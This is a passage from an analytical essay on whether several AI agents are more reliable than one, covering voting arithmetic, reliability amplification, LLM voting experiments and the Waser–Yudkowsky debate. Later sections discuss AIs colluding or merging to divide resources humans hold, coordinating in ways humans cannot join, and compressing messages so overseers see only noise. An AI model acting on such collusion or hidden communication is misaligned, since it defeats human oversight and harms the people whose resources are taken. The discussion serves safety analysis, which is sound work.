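Mixing unlike parts can even create failures that neither agent would have had. Ron and colleagues describe two ways to test whether an angle is almost straight. One program measures the inside angle and compares it with a threshold slightly below 180 degrees, while the other measures the outside angle and uses a threshold slightly above 180. Both methods work, apart from rounding errors in very close cases. But a merged program that took its measurement from one and its threshold from the other would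 give wrong answers even though no part had failed. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't cover this, because he assumes that a working part in one copy can do the job of the same part in another.

Designers can prevent such mismatches by specifying in advance what each part must receive and deliver. The more finely they merge the agents, the more of these details they have to specify, and all the agents share any mistake in them. Merging unlike agents at only a few points lets them differ more, but gives up some of the benefit of having a spare for each part.

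Whether a merged pair of identical agents is more reliable than two different agents that can't merge depends on how many failures the identical agents share. If each runner has three subsystems that each fail on 10% of runs, two different runners that fail independently lose the message 7.3% of the time. A merged pair does better only if its copies share less than about 18% of their failures. Full independence is a generous assumption, given the evidence from language models, but different runners can be more reliable without it. If the identical runners share half of their failures, the different runners are more reliable as long as they share less than about 44% of theirs.

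## Agents that act wrongly instead of stopping

In a stopping failure, an agent or one of its parts falls silent, as when a runner collapses on the road and the town gets no news. In a wrong-action failure, the agent or part carries on but gives a wrong result. A runner who garbles the message, for example, may cause the town to open its gates to the wrong army. Yudkowsky's parable and the argument from failure sets include only stopping failures.

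Spare parts help much less when a part acts wrongly than when it stops. A second heart helps as soon as the first one stops. But if a merged runner has two memories and one has garbled the message, he can tell from the disagreement that one is wrong but not which. With three memories, he can trust the two that agree. A merged agent made from three copies can therefore survive two stopped parts of the same kind, but only one part that acts wrongly.

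### When any copy can act

Suppose ten copies of an agent each have a 1% chance of doing something harmful, independently of the others, and none of them needs the others' permission. All ten behave well with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the chance that at least one does harm is 9.6%. If each of m copies acts wrongly with probability w, the chance of harm is

1 − (1 − w)^m

Adding separate copies of an agent raises both the chance that a message is delivered and the risk of harm. The copies are in parallel for delivery, because one success is enough, but in series for avoiding harm, because every copy must behave well. For example, twelve runners are more likely than one to bring a general his orders, but also more likely to bring him false ones.

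A merged agent made from the ten copies may be safer, depending on how it uses its parts. If the spares wait until a working part stops, only one set of parts acts at any time, and the risk stays close to 1%. If each copy's parts can still trigger an action on their own, the risk is 9.6% again.

Shared faults make redundancy less useful, but they also make this kind of harm less frequent. If a tenth of each copy's wrong actions come from causes that affect all ten copies, as in the beta-factor model, the chance of harm falls to 8.7%. If the copies always go wrong together, the chance is 1%, but all ten then act wrongly at once and may do more damage.

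### The unilateralist's curse

A member of a group can act wrongly even if nobody in the group malfunctions or means harm. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin decided that a few would do little harm and had one or two dozen brought from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

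*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to introduce a general problem. Several agents can each carry out a project alone, and all of them want to do so only if it is good for everyone. They judge its value independently, and each may overestimate or underestimate it. A harmful project goes ahead if even the agent with the highest estimate wrongly thinks it is good, which is more likely in a larger group. The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overvalued the prize.

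In their model, the project has a true value V, and each agent's estimate is V plus a random error. Let F(d) be the probability that the error is at most d. An agent wrongly approves of a harmful project if the error is larger than −V, which has probability

p = 1 − F(−V)

If any agent can act alone, the project goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for the ten copies. When V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent goes ahead about 16% of the time. At least one of four agents does so about half the time.

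Requiring everyone's consent is an obvious remedy, but it gives each agent a veto, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as the same problem in reverse. They illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel promised to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld.

The table applies their model to five agents and compares a harmful project (value −1) with a beneficial one (value +1).

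| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project does not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Any agent can act alone | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 57.8% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| They act on their average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Agents can't tell which projects they have misjudged, so requiring more of them to agree makes every project less likely to go ahead. This reduces wrong actions but increases missed opportunities. Majority voting makes both errors rarer than they are for a lone agent because it uses five judgements instead of one. Averaging does better still because it also uses how strongly each agent approves or disapproves. A merged agent that pooled its copies' evidence could do the same if their errors were independent.

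Agents who cannot communicate can instead become more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four agents should each act only if their estimate of a project's value exceeds 1, assuming that good and bad projects are equally common and most have values near zero. In their example, this lowers the chance that a harmful project goes ahead from about 50% to 8.8%, but raises the chance that nobody carries out a beneficial one from 0.06% to 6.3%. Another remedy is to let one person decide, even someone chosen for an irrelevant reason such as being the tallest. This removes the group's bias towards action but wastes the other agents' judgement.

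*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse affects only agents who act on their own estimates without taking the other agents into account, which rational agents would not do.

Another objection is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals acting when most of their peers thought they shouldn't, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the United States was doing in Vietnam, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of it. These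 possibilities make the curse hard to test against history, but they don't affect the arithmetic for copies of a machine that sometimes acts wrongly.

### Voting on whole runs and on single steps

A group that votes must also decide what to vote on. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each copy gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. A single copy then succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%.

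If three copies each do the whole job and at least two must be right, the chance of success is 3r² − 2r³, where r is the chance that one run is right. With r at 36.6%, this gives 30.4%, which is worse than using one agent. Voting on whole runs helps only when each run is right more than half the time, which here would require a job of 68 steps or fewer.

If the copies vote after every step and all continue from the winning answer, the same formula applies to single steps. Each vote is right 99.97% of the time, so all 100 votes are right 97.1% of the time.

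The table compares these results with the ones for stopping failures, where one working copy is enough.

| Arrangement | Failures stop the copy | Failures give a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Three separate runs | 74.5% | 30.4% |
| Three copies combined at every step | 99.99% | 97.1% |

Voting after every step merges the copies, and the argument from failure sets still works if we compare it with a vote on whole runs. If at least two of the three runs contain no mistakes, every step has at least two correct answers, so voting after every step would also have succeeded. But the argument doesn't work if someone can recognise a correct result. Suppose one copy makes no mistakes while the other two make the same mistake on one step. Voting after each step then goes wrong, but someone who could check the three separate results would find the correct one. Merging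 by vote can therefore be worse than keeping separate copies, even with a perfect voter.

Voting also requires the correct answer to get more votes than any single wrong answer. If each copy has a 40% chance of getting a difficult step right, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, a vote among three copies is right 35.2% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right only about 2% of the time. If the wrong copies give many different answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes.

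The voter can also fail. If it outputs the wrong answer on 1% of steps even when the copies vote correctly, the chance of finishing the job correctly falls from 97.1% to 35.5%, slightly below a single agent's.

### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann studied unreliable voters in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and published in 1956. He called circuits "organisms" and their parts "organs". According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he suspected that reliable circuits could be built from noisy parts because animal brains carry out long computations with such parts.

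His "majority organ" takes three inputs, each a 0 or a 1, and outputs the value that appears at least twice. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the organ reverses its output with probability ε. The majority of the inputs is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the organ fails 1% of the time and its inputs are wrong 5% of the time, its output is wrong 1.7% of the time. Another round of voting, among three such outputs, lowers this to 1.1%. Further rounds bring the error rate towards a stable level, which we find by setting the output's error rate equal to η:

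η = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

If the voter fails 1% of the time, the error rate settles at 1.03%. Voting cannot reduce the error rate below the voter's own, but it can stop errors from accumulating, however long the computation is, so it has to happen throughout the computation and not only at the end. *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* describes the same choice for a computer with unreliable parts, which can correct its errors either once at the end or after each part.

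The formula also shows when voting stops working. If the organ fails 10% of the time, the stable error rate is 14.6%. If it fails one time in six, the error rate reaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation and the Replacement of Measurements* (2016) gives the same limit of 1/6 for von Neumann's method. *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009) reports that Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller later found that no other choice of three-input gates can tolerate a higher failure rate in circuits where each output feeds only one later gate.

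The calculation holds only if the three inputs err independently, and each new round of voting needs three new inputs. Von Neumann therefore used many wires to carry copies of each signal and many organs to vote on them. One voter that sends its answer to everything after it would still be a single point of failure.

### Reliability amplification

In October 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether a similar method could make AI systems more trustworthy. He had proposed combining many weak agents into a slower but more capable one, and recognised that this could make bad behaviour more likely, because one bad agent may spoil the result. He called reversing this loss of reliability "reliability amplification".

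Christiano imagines drawing an agent at random from a collection in which nearly all are well-meaning. With a small probability ε, the agent drawn is an adversary trying to cause harm. The goal is to combine several such agents into a system that is about as capable as one of them but less likely to behave badly.

His method draws three agents and has them discuss a decision before each proposes an action. Each agent then approves any number of the proposals, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If ε is 1%, two or more of the agents are adversaries only about 0.03% of the time. A single adversary is the harder case, and occurs about 2.9% of the time. Picking one of the three proposals at random would leave the risk at 1%, so voting helps only if the well-meaning agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they always reject the adversary's proposal,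 the risk falls to 0.03%. If the adversary's proposal wins one time in ten, the risk is about 0.32%.

Tasks with several steps are harder, because each agent may have its own plan. If the group adopts the first step of one agent's plan and that agent later fails, the others may not know how to continue. Christiano therefore wants the agents to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. This is an extra condition on merging, since the runners' hearts could replace each other without a shared plan.

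Christiano names three differences between his method and ordinary redundant computation. One is that agents may have many acceptable answers to choose from, whereas a repeated calculation has a single correct answer. Suppose each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers can't recognise one another's as good, they can't single out the bad answer, and the risk of choosing it cannot fall below 1%.

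His method also needs agents of similar ability. If a draw usually produces a friendly human but occasionally a malicious superintelligence, two humans who deliberate with the superintelligence may follow its advice. Even an adversary that cannot get its own proposal adopted might steer the others towards worse proposals of their own.

The last difference is that deliberation takes time. Three computers can repeat a calculation without slowing one another down, but agents that have to argue and vote have less time to think about the problem. Christiano was unsure whether they could make up for this.

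Christiano's ε is the chance of drawing a bad agent, not the chance that every agent will fail on a given question. Drawing one agent and copying it twice would therefore not improve reliability, because the copies would all be good or all be bad. The method also doesn't handle questions on which most agents fail, since a vote would make failure on them more likely. Christiano treats these questions as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

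### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on single steps to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves.

They gave each move to a new call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. Meyerson and colleagues collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and the wrong votes all agree with one another, the winning answer is right with probability

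1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues observed an error rate of about one in a thousand for the model's shorter responses. At that rate, a single agent would have practically no chance of making a million moves without a mistake. Requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a lead of three would give 99.9%. They required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

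Voting on longer stretches of moves would have been much more expensive, because two copies usually agree on a long stretch only if both get every move right, which becomes less likely as the stretch gets longer. Under the paper's cost formula, if each move is 99% reliable and the copies vote on a thousand moves at a time, a usable vote costs about 23,000 times as much per move as when they vote on each move separately.

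The votes were not entirely independent. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were very long or had the wrong format, because the model was more likely to have made a reasoning error when it produced them. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if the votes were independent. Even with the filter, one move needed 18 votes. In sample answers for that move, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and so treated the largest disk as the top one.

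The puzzle avoids two of Christiano's difficulties. The strategy allows only one correct move at each point, so the copies don't have to choose among good answers. Each answer records the position of every disk, so any copy can continue from it without knowing another copy's plan. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a language model can follow known instructions for a very long time, but weak evidence about tasks in which agents must find their own plan. In a smaller test, agents multiplied pairs of six-digit numbers and also had to divide the work themselves. They voted on how to break up each multiplication and on the answers, and got about 95% of the multiplications right.

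### Voting among three models

*More Agents, More Reliable?* tested a vote among different models on a more practical task. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) used a system that reads a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency website and lists its official hazard statements. They gave three models the same saved pages for nine substances, ten times each, and counted an answer as correct only if its list matched the agency's exactly.

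No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The table gives the results for the other seven.

| Arrangement | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 |

The models voted on each hazard statement separately, not on the whole list. If one model leaves out one statement and another leaves out a different one, each omitted statement still gets two votes, so the final list is correct. This is the messenger argument again, with the omitted statements in place of the bad heart and the bad knees.

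The vote was much more reliable than the weakest model, but it didn't clearly beat the best one, GPT-5-mini. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have good reason to prefer voting, though it would have gained them nothing in these runs if they had already known.

The vote failed only once, when a stopping failure coincided with a wrong action. A Gemini call failed because of a server error, and the fallback rule then required the two remaining models to agree. One of them left out a statement, which was enough to make the result wrong.

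Tunctürk and colleagues also allowed for failures of the voter itself. If the voter fails with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability Φ, they estimate the system's chance of failure as

v + (1 − v)Φ

Even if the models never fail, the system still fails with probability v, so adding models can't bring the failure rate below v. With v at 0.1%, the vote has an estimated failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2%, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model and 8.2% to 12.6% for the middle one. Raising v to 5% increases the vote's range to 8.3% to 10.8%, which removes most of its advantage over the middle model. The estimates for the vote are probably too high, because the formula counts any two failed models as a failed vote, even if they make different mistakes.

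Nine substances are too few to establish how often the models fail together. If their failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together on about three runs, but they never did. However, all seven of Gemini's failures were on one substance, and Qwen's were on three others. If each model's difficult substances were chosen at random from the seven, the two models would have had none in common four times in seven. Repeating each question ten times shows how much a model's answers vary, but it can't replace testing more substances.

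### Teams with and without a coordinator

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single language-model agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming. They report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents but only 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked the others' work.

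These figures are estimates of how much extra computation came from failures to coordinate, based on records of the agents' work. They do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. For tasks that ended in failure, Kim and colleagues put the increase at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times. Average success rates were 46.6% for single agents, 37.0% for independent teams and 46.3% for teams with a coordinator, so independent teams failed about 1.18 times as often as single agents, and coordinated teams failed about equally often. The larger error measure also had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams.

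The independent teams also differed from the separate runners in the parable because the system joined the agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote. One agent's correct answer was therefore not enough, and nothing removed the wrong ones. The experiment measures how much performance suffers when agents are combined without any checking, and it can't be used to determine how often at least one of them was right.

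Coordinators caught some mistakes. They reduced the rate at which agents forgot earlier information from 24.1% in independent teams to 8.3%. But coordination also introduced new failures, such as misunderstood messages, which affected 1.8% of cases with a coordinator and 12.4% when the agents could also talk among themselves.

Whether a team did better than a single agent depended mainly on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could study different sources at the same time, coordinated teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents. Independent teams also scored 57% higher, so much of the gain came from dividing the work rather than checking it. In a planning task where each step depended on the last, coordinated teams scored 50.3% lower than single agents, and independent teams scored 70% lower.

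Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so messages between agents left less computing for solving the problem. Christiano expected this loss of thinking time. In one planning example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. The coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took a single search and every agent could already see the inventory.

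## Whether many minds differ from one mind

Mark Waser objected that a single AI might take wrong actions, a risk the parable leaves out. In his scenario, which Yudkowsky quoted before answering it, a friendly AI thinks of an improvement to its own goals, tests it, finds nothing wrong and adopts it. Circumstances then change unexpectedly, and the new goals turn out to be catastrophic for humanity. But three other friendly AIs in close contact with the first have not made the change. They recognise the danger and outvote the first AI, which restores its old goals.

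Yudkowsky replied that if a group of AIs can solve a problem, he would expect a matching solution that uses only one. If he is right, Waser's four AIs are no safer than one AI could be.

### What the vote depends on

Waser's vote succeeds only if the other three AIs still have their old goals. This is far from certain, because the change looked like an improvement and passed its tests. If each of the three independently had a 90% chance of adopting it, the chance that all three rejected it would be only one in a thousand. If just one had adopted it, the vote would be tied.

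The AIs therefore have to hold back on purpose, for example by letting only one of them try out new goals at a time. This helps more the longer the others wait before copying the change. If the unusual circumstances have a 10% chance of arising each year and the others wait five years, they have a 41% chance of seeing the fault before they copy it.

The first AI also has to accept the result of the vote, or the others would have to force it. Waser describes it as mistaken but still mostly Friendly, with nearly all the right values, so it gives way when the others object.

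A single AI could use the same safeguard. It could store three copies of its old goals, check its new goals against them whenever circumstances change, and undo the new goals if they conflict with the old ones. Yudkowsky seems to have had this kind of matching solution in mind. The safeguard works only if the AI's new goals can't alter the stored copies, just as Waser's vote works only if the other AIs don't adopt the change.

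### A team is also a system

Yudkowsky presents the equivalence as an expectation and doesn't prove it, but we can reconstruct an argument for it. Take any team of AIs, together with the rule by which it reaches decisions. The whole team receives information and produces actions, so we can describe it as one system. Every team is therefore also a single system, and if V measures how well a system performs,

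max V over all single systems ≥ max V over all teams

The best member of a larger set can't be worse than the best member of a smaller set inside it. The argument from failure sets also relies on one set containing another.

The inequality is true, but "single" has a much weaker meaning there than in the parable. The merged runner pools his parts, whereas in the argument about teams, four AIs that share only a voting rule already count as one system. Calling them one system doesn't change how they behave. The argument is a good reply to anyone who rejects a design only because it counts as one AI, but it gives no reason to pool the parts of several AIs, so Waser could accept it and still build four AIs.

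It also compares only the best designs, which builders may never find. Suppose five of 100 possible systems are teams, and that four of the teams and six of the other systems are safe. The best system overall is at least as good as the best team. But builders who can't tell which designs are safe have an 80% chance of choosing a safe one if they pick a team at random, and only a 10% chance if they pick at random from all 100.

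In his January 2004 exchange with Goertzel, Yudkowsky himself argued that correctly calculating that a badly made AI has a 1% chance of being Friendly would take far more skill than building one with a 99.99% chance. If designs are that hard to judge, builders can't take much comfort from the existence of an excellent single design. Yudkowsky could reply that teams are just as hard to judge, which may be true but doesn't follow from the inequality.

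Comparisons between real teams and single agents are hard to interpret because the teams often use more resources. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that a team of Claude models did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 on Anthropic's internal research test. The team also used 3.75 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The result may justify paying for a team, but a single agent might have done as well with the same resources.

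### Checks that need separation

Some safeguards work only because the agents are separate. Waser's AIs adopt changes at different times, so a fault can appear in one before the others copy it. Distance keeps a local disaster from reaching every agent, and different authors make somewhat different mistakes. Agents may also need different information, because a reviewer given the same false report is likely to reach the same false conclusion.

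*The Pando Problem*, an essay on what counts as an individual AI, suggests an experiment that shows why sharing too much information can spoil a contest. A person holds a toothpick in each hand and makes the hands fence with each other. The person can easily act out a fight, but having a real one is hard because the brain that plans each attack also controls the defence. An AI that used one part of itself to criticise another might have the same difficulty.

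Builders can include all these separations in a single system by storing old goals where new ones can't affect them, putting computers on different continents, and giving the system's critics different information. But each measure keeps parts of the system separate, whereas the runners pooled theirs when they merged.

### Paperclips and staples

In Yudkowsky's main example of the equivalence, one AI cares only about paperclips and another cares only about staples. If they are about equally powerful, they may prefer to divide the solar system instead of fighting over it. This does not protect humans, because both AIs do better if they also divide whatever humans are using. To us, the result would look much like a single AI that wanted both paperclips and staples.

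Suppose, for illustration, that humans hold 10% of the solar system's resources. If the two AIs leave humans alone and split the rest, each gets 45%, but if they take everything, each gets 50%. If they fight a war that destroys a fifth of all resources, and each has an even chance of winning the remainder, each can expect only 40%. Both prefer either bargain to a war, and both prefer the bargain that leaves humans with nothing. A single AI that wanted both products would also take everything, since it would have 100% instead of 90%.

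Two AIs that did not evolve as humans did would have no reason to extend their agreement to anyone too weak to disrupt it. People may still expect the AIs to agree on a law that protects everyone. Yudkowsky attributes this expectation to a sense of fairness that humans evolved because it helped their ancestors deal with one another. Humans still have it where it brings them no advantage, just as they still crave sugar when food is plentiful. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares the AIs' attitude to that of people who see a farmer take eggs from his hens and don't conclude that he will steal from his neighbours.

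Yudkowsky then supposes that humans somehow acquire a serious threat against both AIs, and asks why they couldn't use the same threat against a single AI. Some threats would work in both cases. If humans held 10% of all resources and could destroy 15% of the total while resisting, taking their share would leave 85%, which is less than the 90% available without a fight. Leaving humans alone would then be better both for a single AI and for two AIs that split the resources equally.

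But humans can also threaten to help one AI against the other, which requires at least two AIs. Suppose each AI has 49% of all military strength and humans have 2%, and that any alliance with more than half is sure to win. Each AI can win by allying with the other or with humans, so humans are as useful an ally as a much stronger AI. If the two AIs merge, they have 98% of the strength and don't need humans. The number of AIs therefore matters to humans here, even though nobody's strength or goals have changed.

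This narrow exception applies only if the AIs are almost equally strong, humans can make a deal with an AI before the AIs make a deal with each other, and that AI keeps its promise to humans after it has won.

### Whether capable AIs would act as one

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes several ways capable AIs might reach an agreement that humans couldn't join. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds to check that neither intends to cheat, or redesign themselves to make their honesty easy to verify. They might also supervise the building of a third AI that represents them both, or merge directly. Humans would have trouble taking part because they probably couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. If any of these methods works, having several AIs protects humans only until the AIs use it.

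AIs might coordinate without communicating. *The Pando Problem* points out that if two systems have similar designs and training, each can treat its own decision as evidence of what the other will do, and then play its part in a joint plan.

All these possibilities depend on abilities that AIs may be slow to acquire. Two AIs can't add their goals together unless they can state them, and a trained system may have no explicit list of its goals. Inspecting a mind also helps only if the inspector can be sure it is seeing the program that is actually running. *The Artificial Self* adds that people can copy, edit and simulate an AI without its knowledge, so it faces different strategic problems from a human with the same goals. For example, an AI that receives an offer from another AI may have to consider whether someone staged it as a test.

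Even copies of one model can have different goals. A commenter on *The Artificial Self* thinks AIs coordinate unusually well mainly when people have designed them to work together, as with groups of coding agents assigned to one task. A customer's shopping agent would have much less reason to share information with a group of sales agents, even if the same model ran all of them, because their instructions give them opposing interests.

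*Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* criticises a well-known argument that a large population of AIs could overpower humanity. Much of the argument seems to assume a central body that keeps an up-to-date picture of the world and directs all the AIs' actions. Such a body would be a combining part, and it could fail just as the merged runner's joint could.

In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler distinguishes several instances of one system from diverse systems that have different roles and may be adversaries. He recommends building AI services of the second kind and calls the resulting arrangements "open agencies", as opposed to opaque, unitary agents. He answers the objection that splitting an AI into services leaves either services too weak to matter or at least one that contains the whole problem of making AI safe. Drexler replies that his argument about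 collusion doesn't assume any limit on the services' intelligence.

The objection is strong if one service could overpower all the others, because everyone's safety would then depend on that service. If none could, a dangerous service would need help, and safety would depend largely on Drexler's question of whether the others would collude with it. Nobody has settled how often very capable AIs would collude. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) treats a single dominant AI and a fairly stable population of competing and cooperating AIs as two possible futures.

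That essay also considers a population that copies itself until it runs out of energy and then evolves by natural selection. In his letter, Yudkowsky attributes the human distinction between individuals and groups partly to goals that refer to the person who has them. If someone copies a person who wants to be rich, the two copies may become rivals, but copies of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips have no reason to care which of them makes the paperclips. Natural selection could favour AIs that put their own copies first, so AIs that start with a common goal might not keep it.

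### Values that every copy lacks

If no copy of an AI cares about humans, neither separating nor merging the copies will help, because they all lack the same thing. Yudkowsky made this point to Goertzel, writing that if the best AI someone can build isn't good enough, a million copies "don't have independent chances of success". He compared Goertzel's plan to putting a lottery ticket under a hat and lifting the hat twenty times. A man who treats each lift as a separate 20% chance of finding a winning ticket will calculate that he is almost certain to win, even though the ticket is the same every time.

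Merging goals doesn't supply the missing value either. Suppose two AIs with goals U₁ and U₂ merge and agree to pursue a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

If neither U₁ nor U₂ depends on how well humans fare, U doesn't depend on it either, whatever weights the AIs choose.

The result is more hopeful if each AI has roughly human values with random errors. Suppose a thousand such AIs bargain as equals and settle on the average of their goals. If their errors are independent, the average has a typical error only about 3% as large as a single AI's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 71%. The second case seems more realistic, because AIs that learn from similar data are likely to share many misunderstandings. In both cases, a single AI with the averaged goals would do as well as the thousand, so the benefit comes from averaging different errors.

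### Collectives of general AIs

People also disagree about whether a group is easier to understand and control than one large AI. Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) compares a group of AGIs (artificial general intelligences), each of which can do many kinds of intellectual work by itself, with a single AGI that can do as much high-level work as the whole group. Ngo expected such groups to be common, since even someone who trains only one AGI will want to copy it to get more work done.

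Ngo thought humans might find the group easier to understand, because its members have to exchange information in a standard language. Its designers could also limit how much the members send one another. In a comment on the essay, Donald Hobson replied that a tight limit gives the AIs a reason to compress their messages, and that well-compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who can't decode them.

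Ngo also expected the group to be easier to reorganise, because its members can change how they work together, whereas training shapes the parts of a single AGI to fit one another closely. He thought this close fit would make the single AGI more efficient. For example, he suggested that a human with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together. Hobson saw no evidence that an AI's internal structure must be hard to change, as a human brain's is.

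A single AGI would be easier to retrain, because its builders can give it a new objective and train it as before. In a group, it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a good result. One member's first attempts at a new skill may also interfere with the others' work, and the resulting drop in reward teaches that member to stop practicing the skill.

Ngo expected a group to pursue goals less consistently than a single AGI, because its members may want different things. But competition among them could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. He concluded that it was unclear which would be safer if both were trained the same way, and that the training method probably mattered more.

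These practical differences remain even if we describe the group as one system. Ngo also objected that one has to know a single AGI is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its builders intended, before handing it all of one's resources. Yudkowsky would want to know this about every member of a group.

### Whether the dispute is about words

Waser knew that Yudkowsky saw no important difference between several AIs in close communication and one AI divided by partitions. He replied that an AI with enough partitions should count as several AIs, and that an AI whose partitions were too weak for that needed more of them. Yudkowsky didn't answer this point. He wrote that he was too busy to explain, and that he had usually already thought of whatever others suggested.

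If every team is a single system and every well-partitioned system is a team, Waser and Yudkowsky could disagree about whether the same machine is one mind or many. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* similarly concedes that the question of how many AIs there are is probably "more semantic than substantive". It uses "a single AI" for any amount of powerful machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself as it grows.

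Hobson also doubted that a natural boundary separates one AI from many. He proposed two tests. One is whether parts of the system have different final goals, so that one part might act unpredictably to stop another from anticipating it. The other is whether both halves of the system would keep pursuing goals if someone cut every cable between them.

The tests can give opposite answers. Two copies of the paperclip AI on different planets would both keep working if they lost contact, but they have no conflict of interest. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* describes the reverse case, in which one language model plays three characters in a game and receives a separate reward for each. The characters have conflicting goals, but they all depend on the same network, so cutting a connection could not separate them.

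The argument over how many AIs there are is largely about wording, but whether to partition them is a substantive design choice. Waser wanted partitions strong enough that one part could catch another's mistake, and builders can include or omit them whether they call the result one AI or many. Yudkowsky was more concerned with how AIs come to value humans at all, which partitions don't explain. Both could be right, since Waser's safeguard is meant for AIs that already have good values and might lose them.

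### What can merge

Agents can share some things and keep others separate. *Decomposing Agency* argues that the features that make something an agent can in principle belong to separate components joined by scaffolding. The runner arithmetic applies to only some kinds of merging.

| What merges | Example | Does the arithmetic apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | Each computer can replace another | Yes, if failed parts stop and their spares take over |
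| Memories | Several agents can use one another's notes | Yes for lost notes, no for false ones |
| Goals | One AI wants both paperclips and staples | No |
| Decisions | Distant copies follow one plan | No |

If two agents keep separate copies of the same notes and can read each other's, either copy can serve both agents when the other is lost. But a false note may mislead both agents. If they share only one set of notes, they have no backup, and losing it affects both.

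A runner with several hearts can keep going if only one works, but merged goals don't replace one another, and each gets only part of the weight. If one AI in ten cares about humans and all ten merge on equal terms, concern for humans makes up a tenth of the merged AI's goals. That might be plenty if humans need only a small part of the solar system, or far too little if the other nine goals require the Earth.

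Decisions can merge even when bodies and memories stay separate. In February 2004, Keith Henson asked on the SL4 list how two copies of an AI, several million light years apart, could steer their galaxies away from a collision. The copies can't consult each other in time, and if they choose incompatible directions, they may steer the galaxies into each other. If each copy chose between two directions at random, their choices would be incompatible half the time.

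Yudkowsky suggested that both copies store an identical, simple "reference mind" before they separate. Each would give it only the information that both copies have, so it would produce the same plan for both. Each copy would then carry out its own part, using everything it knew. The drawback is that the plan must ignore information that only one copy has. Yudkowsky thought that the more important it was for the copies to coordinate perfectly, the more of this information they should discard.

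Henson objected that twins who can communicate only by sailing ship may have the same interests but are still different individuals. Yudkowsky agreed that a mind spread that far apart couldn't stay an ordinary human mind, but thought this needn't matter to an AI that only wants paperclips. The AI's copies have separate bodies, so a broken computer in one galaxy doesn't stop the copy in another, but a mistake in the reference mind would mislead both. The failure-set argument therefore can't settle whether they are safer than copies that decide separately.

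## The rules against relying on one agent

### Counting runners instead of failures

The culture in the parable learned its rule from runners who couldn't merge, so people could follow the rule by counting runners, without asking which failures it protected the message against. Yudkowsky sees the same habit in human planning generally, and writes that people look for solutions that use many humans because they have no way to use "one big human".

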